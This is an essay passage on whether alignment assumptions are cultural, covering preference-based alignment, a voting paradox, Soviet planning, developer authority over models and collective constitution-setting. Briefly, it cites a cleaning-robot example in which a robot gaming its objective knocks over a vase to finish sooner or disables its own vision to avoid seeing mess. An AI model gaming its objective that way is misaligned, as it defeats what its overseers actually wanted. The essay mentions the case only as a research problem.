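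Another common assumption is that human values are preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. By preferences he means everything a person might care about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) disagree. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people form preferences from values and reasons that a ranking of preferences leaves out, and that some values cannot be compared on one scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

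Preferences are also hard to combine. Suppose three neighbours vote on what to build:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Park | School | Road |
| Boris | School | Road | Park |
| Clara | Road | Park | School |

Two of the three neighbours prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. A machine that follows the majority therefore has no best plan to choose, even though each neighbour's preferences are consistent.

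The mathematical form of this assumption is not specific to any country. The economists at TsEMI also looked for a quantity to maximise, and Viktor Volkonskii wanted to base it on what users demanded. The cultural part is the belief that a person's preference carries authority because it is their own. Liberal societies tend to accept that belief, while the Party claimed to know what people needed. Standards for social roles would not settle this disagreement, because somebody has to write them. Specialists would have largely written Vasily Nemchinov's "scientifically based norms", whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards.

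Companies also assume that they may set a model's aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that use the models, and those instructions above the wishes of ordinary users. Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. A company's principles do not meet this test merely because it owns the model.

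For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a model, then trained one on the result. This was an improvement on asking nobody, but the organisers decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training, and people outside the United States had no vote.

The developer's authority comes mainly from property law, not from a national way of thinking or mathematical convenience. Soviet planners gave the same authority to the state. In both cases, someone at the top sets the aims, and their right to do so is not part of the technical problem.

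The assumption most likely to be cultural is that society is only the background to the problem of controlling a machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess. These are useful problems to study, but the paper says little about who owns the robot or what happens to the cleaner it replaces, and it leaves the wider social and economic effects to others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote with Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and others, argues that institutions need aligning as well as AI systems, because an AI system that faithfully serves its organisation can still do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with those of other people.

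Soviet writers as different as "Materialist" and Ilyenkov would have started with the owner and the cleaner. Their Marxist education made that natural, so culture does seem to have made a difference here. But most of them, including the 1955 defenders of cybernetics, examined only the other side's society. American engineers who leave the company out of the problem make a similar omission, since each group takes the institutions it works for as given.
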